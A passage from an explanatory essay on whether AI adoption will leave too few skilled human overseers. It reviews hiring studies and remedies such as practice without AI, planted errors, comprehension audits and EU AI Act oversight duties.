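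*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms instead of occupations. The latest version, from May 2026, uses the résumés of about 65 million American workers. It counts a firm as having adopted generative AI if the firm has advertised a job for someone to build the technology into its work. Junior employment at these firms began to fall relative to other firms in early 2023 and was down about 9% after six quarters, while senior employment kept growing. The main cause of the junior decline was again slower hiring, and promotions rose only slightly.

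The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, which seems too early for firms to have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If those expectations were wrong, hiring could recover. But in a field with long training, even a few years of reduced hiring would leave a shortage of experts that lasts for decades. The comparison doesn't measure how many juniors are missing from the economy as a whole, because people these firms didn't hire may have found similar jobs elsewhere.

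The same pattern of fewer hires with few extra departures appears in Sweden, according to the economics site ProMarket. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed hiring, especially of juniors. It also cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible effect on total employment. These results are compatible because young workers are a small part of the workforce.

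### Other explanations for the decline

Several economists think something other than AI explains most of the fall in junior hiring. *Looking for the Ladder*, by Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, questions whether the timing fits. Their data on job advertisements show the decline starting before ChatGPT's release, according to Engineering Prompts' *AI and jobs*. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar result for unemployment risk and links it to the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. It also finds that the risk stopped rising after ChatGPT's release, when AI's effect should have been growing.

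Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends had started to diverge earlier. In their data, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 came after November 2022, and the decline continued long after interest rates had peaked, so interest rates are unlikely to explain it.

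Remote work is a stronger rival explanation. The jobs that AI can do are often jobs that people can do from home, and beginners may be less worth hiring if nobody sits next to them to teach them the work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

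Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat this analysis on their payroll data and found that exposure to AI still predicted a fall. They attribute the disagreement to the different data, though the two teams also defined junior workers differently. Both causes could be contributing, and they are hard to separate because they affect mostly the same jobs.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This is good news for graduates, but it is limited evidence about the supply of experts, because a law graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed but does not gain experience as a lawyer there.

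For the supply of experts, the cause of the decline in entry-level hiring matters less than its size. Built In's *Remote Work May Be a Bigger Threat to New Grads Than AI* reports that entry-level hiring in Lambert and Schindler's data was 29% lower in 2023–2025 than in 2017–2019, while senior hiring rose by more than 5%. If intake in the example field fell permanently by 29%, the field would have about 9,000 experts after 18 years and 7,100 in the long run. With the 19% gap from the payroll data, it would have about 9,400 and 8,100, and neither decline is close to the halving in the example.

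Even these figures are only illustrative, because the hiring data cover a few unusual years and mix jobs that lead to deep expertise with jobs that don't. None of the studies follows people long enough to show who becomes an expert. If remote work rather than AI caused the decline, a field would still have fewer people able to check AI's work. The remedies would differ, however, because bringing trainees back to the office doesn't help if employers no longer have work for them.

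### Could fewer experts be enough?

Each expert may be able to oversee more work, which is the most direct answer to these worries. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. At that rate, about 5,600 people could do the reading that used to take 10,000.

However, that saving came largely from replacing two readers with one, which also removed a check. The amount of work to oversee can also grow. If AI doubles the number of outputs each expert can check but produces ten times as many, a field needs five times as many experts to check the same share of them. Averages can also hide shortages in small specialties. If 20 people in the world can judge a certain kind of proof, losing half of them could leave only one or two with time to look at any given result.

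AI might also train experts faster. In the example field, cutting training from eight years to four would let employers correct a mistake four years sooner. It would have less effect on the long-run number of experts. With 200 entrants a year and careers that average 25 years, the field has 5,000 experts. If everyone began work four years earlier and retired at the same age, it would have 5,800.

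Faster training also depends on learners doing the practice themselves. *When the Scaffold Stays On* models learners who do so if they expect a test without AI, and otherwise let the AI do the work. In Garicano and Rayo's model, firms already stretch training beyond what learning requires because they profit from the trainee's labour, so a firm might not want to use an AI tutor that could teach everything in two years, even though it would be useful to trainees.

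People may also develop new skills for overseeing AI, such as recognizing where AI systems tend to fail, writing specifications and testing what an agent has built. The firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study were already advertising for people to bring generative AI into their work. Rayo thinks universities could help by teaching general principles from several disciplines, which he expects to make people better at judging AI's output.

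People could probably learn these skills in much less than eight years, so a field that noticed a shortage could respond before it got much worse. But quick training doesn't replace knowledge of the field, and the physicians in Pakistan showed automation bias despite their 20-hour course.

New oversight skills may also depend on the old expertise more than they seem to. The people now learning to supervise AI in law, medicine and programming mostly learned their fields by doing the work themselves, so they can combine that knowledge with the new skills, like the former manual operators Bainbridge described. We therefore can't infer from their performance how well people who learned only the new skills would do.

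## Ways to keep overseers capable

Organisations can act before they run short of capable overseers. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires, and that telling users to double-check the output does little to prevent this. They list more than 20 measures that the companies building or using AI agents could take, such as planted errors and enforced breaks. They draw on earlier research for most of these measures but don't test any of them.

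Practising without AI helps overseers who have lost their skill, while planted errors mainly help those who still have it but have stopped expecting to need it.

### Regular work without AI

Aviation regulators have long told pilots to practise flying by hand. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration reported an increase in manual flying errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed.

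Pilots also have to practise the right things. In the Boeing 747 simulator experiment, pilots had more trouble with navigation than with hand-flying. Those who said they rehearsed instrument failures were no better at diagnosing them, perhaps because pilots who know which failure is coming don't have to diagnose it. Radiologists and programmers would similarly need to practise on unfamiliar cases.

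It isn't clear how often people need to practise. Newly learned physical skills are estimated to fade by half in about 6.5 months. If skill fades at a steady rate, someone who practises monthly would lose about 10% between sessions, and someone who practises quarterly would lose about 27%. Experts probably lose less. But if the Polish endoscopists did lose skill, frequent work without AI didn't prevent it.

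In most jobs, working without AI one day in 20 reduces output only modestly. Someone who gets twice as much done with AI loses 2.5% of their output, and someone who gets 100 times as much done would lose just under 5%.

Having doctors work without AI to maintain their skills may harm patients. Based on the Swedish mammography trial, a programme that screens 100,000 women and reads 5% of their mammograms without AI would find about seven fewer cancers than one that uses AI for all of them. Radiologists can avoid this by practising on old cases with known outcomes, or by reading a new mammogram alone before turning on the AI.

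### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI system's answer first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. An expert can avoid this by recording a judgement before seeing the answer. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this also leaves a record the organisation can study later. Once the right answers are known, the organisation can use it to measure how well each expert does without AI, without a separate test.

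There is some evidence that this works. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several designs that made people think before they accepted an AI system's advice, including one that asked for their own decision first. The 199 participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the system only explained its advice. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction would probably reject those designs. The participants also weren't experts. The study of people who scored teaching videos before seeing an AI system's scores came closer to testing experts, but it had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores first.

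The main drawback of having overseers form their own judgment before seeing the AI's output is the time it takes. A radiologist who reads every scan before consulting the AI saves almost no work, so a hospital might require this only for a random sample of scans. An engineer can't write a large program just to compare it with an AI agent's version. But before the agent changes a program, the engineer can write down what the change should do and which parts of the program it should leave alone. That takes a few minutes and gives the engineer something to check the agent's work against.

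### Planted errors

Airport screeners rarely see a real weapon. Many airports therefore use software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of ordinary bags and then shows the screener whether they caught the fake. An organisation could plant errors in AI outputs in the same way.

Planting errors in the AI's output can show what share of its mistakes reviewers catch, which ordinary results don't. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and also find 16 real ones. If the two kinds are equally hard to spot, there were probably about 20 real errors, and reviewers missed about four. The estimate needs a fair number of planted errors, because a measured catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points with 20 planted errors and about 8 with 100.

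Planted errors could also make people more willing to object. The overseer with a d′ of 2.5 caught only about 8 of the 20 errors among 1,000 outputs. Adding 100 outputs with planted errors would give that overseer 10% more to review and raise the share of wrong outputs from 2% to about 11%. If the overseer adjusted fully to the new rate, they would catch about 13 of the 20 real errors but wrongly flag about 18 good outputs instead of 2.

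Real people probably adjust less neatly than this, but experiments have found a similar effect. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback kept people more willing to report targets during long stretches when targets were rare. Such practice should help experts who have become too reluctant to object, but it wouldn't help the inexperienced radiologists who couldn't tell wrong suggestions from right ones.

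Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers may become good at spotting only the planted ones. Making them realistic is hard when nobody knows what mistakes the next model will make. Someone also has to remove every planted error before the output is used, since one left in a patient's report could harm the patient.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that testing reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers who expect to be judged this way have a reason to flag anything doubtful, so an organisation should count their false alarms too.

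### Interfaces, breaks and rotation

Better software could direct overseers' attention to the decisions that need it. An agent might finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, instead of asking for approval dozens of times. It might also stop before an irreversible step and ask the overseer what they are assuming in approving it.

However, adding explanations to AI outputs doesn't always help overseers judge them. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements about what should be true at a given point in a program. Some of the assertions came with plain-English explanations, but these gave no overall benefit.

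*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who built a small game with a coding agent and people who used a chatbot. Agent users who reviewed each file understood the code better than those who accepted every edit automatically, though they may have been more careful to begin with. On average, they still understood it less well than the chatbot users. Agent users whose code was shorter and had fewer comments also understood it better, so it might help to have agents write less. The study measured understanding and didn't test whether anyone could find a bug.

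The choice of AI system also affects how much people have to review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level, and a set policy determined which cases a clinician would review. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own (72.8% and 72.5%), but to meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. A hospital that compared only their accuracy would have no reason to prefer Sonnet 5, although it would spare clinicians about 100 reviews in every 1,000 cases.

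Breaks and shifts address fatigue, which affects experts too. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI, which would give them practice as well as variety.

When overseers rotate, an engineer who has just taken over a program from a colleague doesn't yet know it well enough to find its faults. Rotation therefore probably suits reading mammograms, where each case can be judged separately, better than a long software project.

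### Testing for a minimum level of understanding

None of these measures guarantees that a given overseer is still competent. Airlines regularly test their pilots in simulators, and nuclear plant operators need a licence. Few people who oversee AI have to meet similar requirements.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least a person in a given job has to understand for their oversight to mean anything. They divide it into three abilities, and think that strength in one can't make up for weakness in another:

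- Verification: finding unsupported steps and contradictions in an output, however fluent it is.
- Reconstruction: working out the reasoning behind a result when the system fails, with limited time and no AI summary.
- Boundary awareness: recognising when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stopping or asking for help.

To test overseers' skills, an employer would have them work without the AI. A programmer might have to diagnose a bug planted in the code, and a doctor might review a patient's chart that contained deliberate errors. If people fall below the minimum, Lin and colleagues say that the organisation should change how they work with the AI, add a second reviewer, give the AI less freedom, or move the responsibility to someone who can handle it. It shouldn't keep blaming people for errors they had no way to catch.

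They argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold, but they offer no data for this. In the mammography experiment with wrong suggestions, the ability to spot them rose with experience, with no obvious point at which it changed sharply. A minimum could still be useful if ability changes gradually, just as a driving test needs a pass mark even though driving ability does too. Someone would have to set that mark for each job, and nobody has yet shown that people who pass such a test catch more AI errors.

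### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea of a minimum into a procedure for the laboratories that build the leading AI systems. They call it a comprehension audit. It resembles the oral examination for a doctorate, and it works as follows:

1. Independent auditors with expert-level knowledge work inside the laboratory for an extended period. They choose a piece of research to audit, such as a new dataset, a change to the training method, or an experiment and its conclusions. They pick some pieces at random and others because of warning signs, such as very little human review.
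2. The auditors study the code, the results and the records of decisions without telling the people responsible.
3. The team then gets notice of a meeting, but not enough time to learn what it should already have known.
4. In the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.
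5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
6. After a failure, the team stops developing the work, and the laboratory pauses the release of anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until the team can show that they understand it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything, and the laboratory has to withdraw the affected releases. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force meanwhile.

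The standard requires the team to have a deep understanding of the design, how the code behaves and the process they followed. They must also be familiar with the main findings and how they analysed them. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does beyond what the field understands. No one person has to know everything, but someone must have understood each important aspect when the team approved the work.

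The audit tests whether people understand their work, which they can do well even if they made a mistake in it. A researcher who approved Claude's fix for a crashing training run because the crashes stopped would probably fail it. In one of Bodkin and colleagues' fictional cases, a team took a shortcut to meet a deadline but passes because they know exactly what they left out.

Auditors can sample because they are looking for a widespread loss of understanding, not for every gap. If a share f of a laboratory's work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

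1 − (1 − f)^n

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. But if only one of 17 audits finds a failure, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 29%, so a laboratory could easily dismiss the failure as an isolated case.

The burden seems small for companies of this size. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take two full-time auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, and the laboratory's staff about 150 hours, not counting the time to bring the auditors in and give them access. The pauses would be a larger burden, and a laboratory racing its competitors would be tempted to make the audits easier. The auditors may also depend on the laboratory for money or access. Bodkin and colleagues would eventually like regulators to require the audits and accredit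 the auditors.

No laboratory has yet tried auditing whether its staff understand their work. A trial could show whether two auditors give the same grades, but if it found no failures, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too easy. A little indirect evidence suggests that audits might change behaviour. In a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

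Neither the audits nor the threshold has been shown to improve error detection. Researchers could test this by planting flaws in copies of recent work and comparing how many the audited and unaudited teams find.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules for overseeing high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the companies that supply these systems must enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias.

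The organisations that use the systems have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them in the job, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems of a type already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

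The same regulation relaxed a broader duty to make sure staff know enough about AI. Companies now have to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the stricter requirement for overseers of high-risk systems remains.

The "necessary competence" that Article 26 requires could mean domain expertise, oversight training or both, and the article doesn't specify how an employer should check that people still have it years later. A hospital could conclude that it must regularly test staff without AI, or that a certificate from 2015 is enough.

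The part about automation bias may achieve even less, since the physicians in Pakistan still showed the bias after AI training. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the Act puts most of the burden on suppliers and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Suppliers can add on-screen warnings, but they don't control working conditions such as how much time a radiologist has for each scan.

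### Can required review make things worse?

Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the requirement therefore gives a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check it, and both the agency and the supplier can blame that person when something goes wrong. The issue is still current. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) observes that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI.

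Green's worry would come true if an agency, counting on human review, accepted more extra errors than its reviewers catch. Suppose the agency would accept a system with 20 errors per 1,000 decisions without review, and its reviewer catches 40% of errors. If it accepts a system with 40 errors, 24 get through and people are worse off. If it accepts one with 30, only 18 get through. A reviewer who catches a share h of the errors makes up for a system with up to 1/(1 − h) times as many. An agency that believes h is 90% when it is really 40% will accept systems with far too many errors.

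Gaube and colleagues agree that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, but they don't conclude that oversight has to fail. They think it must be somebody's assigned job, with training, time and real power to intervene, and that it should be judged by whether it reduces harm. Some oversight can also look at many decisions together. A developer who studies results over several weeks may find a pattern that no individual reviewer could see.

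Green doesn't want to abolish human review, though that argument is a good reply to anyone who does. He wants agencies to show evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works, and then get democratic approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Walter (2023) similarly argues for using human monitors only in cases where they have been shown to prevent harm.

The disagreement is mostly about what to do before there is any evidence. For frequent decisions such as benefit claims, an agency could gather evidence in a few weeks by planting errors and measuring what its reviewers catch, so Green's demand seems reasonable. For rare disasters, nobody can collect such evidence in advance, and removing the reviewers until it exists could be more dangerous than keeping them.

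### Which skills to keep

Some skills aren't worth the time it takes to practise them. Lin and colleagues say that a programmer who oversees AI needs to understand the assumptions built into a program and how it can fail, but doesn't need to remember the exact syntax of a language.

The skill of checking work is harder to separate from the skill of doing it in medicine. Under one proposal, doctors wouldn't have to be able to diagnose patients without AI, but they should be able to list the possible diagnoses and spot contradictions. Those tasks are most of what diagnosing a patient involves. When overseers have to redo the work to check an output, they need to keep the skill of doing it.

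It is safer to give up a skill if an easy check can replace it. Mathematicians who have a correct statement of a theorem in Lean, for example, can use Lean to check the proof instead of reading it line by line for gaps. Debate and critique might make it safer to give up other skills if they turn out to work for people outside the field. The risk also depends on how much warning people get when the AI fails. A pilot may have to take over immediately, whereas a lawyer can spend a week relearning how to draft a clause.

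Some skills help people learn others, as debugging seems to have done for programmers learning Trio. Before a company stops teaching a routine task, it should find out what else people learn from it. The economists' proposal to limit the accuracy of AI advice would avoid the need to choose which skills to keep teaching, but everybody would get worse advice.

Not every overseer has to keep a skill, either. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year, 6 in every 1,000 have cancer, and an AI system normally marks 80% of the cancers. If a few radiologists read a random 5,000 of the mammograms without AI and find 70% of the cancers in them, they will find about 21. The AI should have marked about 17 of those. If a faulty update had cut its detection rate to 50%, it would have marked only 10 or 11, and the programme would know that something was wrong. At two minutes per mammogram, this would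 take about 170 hours of reading a year. The radiologists would have to read several times as much to catch a fault within a month.

This arrangement protects the programme better than individual patients. A woman whose cancer the AI misses still depends on whichever radiologist reads her mammogram, and that radiologist may be out of practice. The small group also needs successors. If new radiologists normally train with AI from the first day, the programme will have to train some of them differently, starting years before the present members retire.
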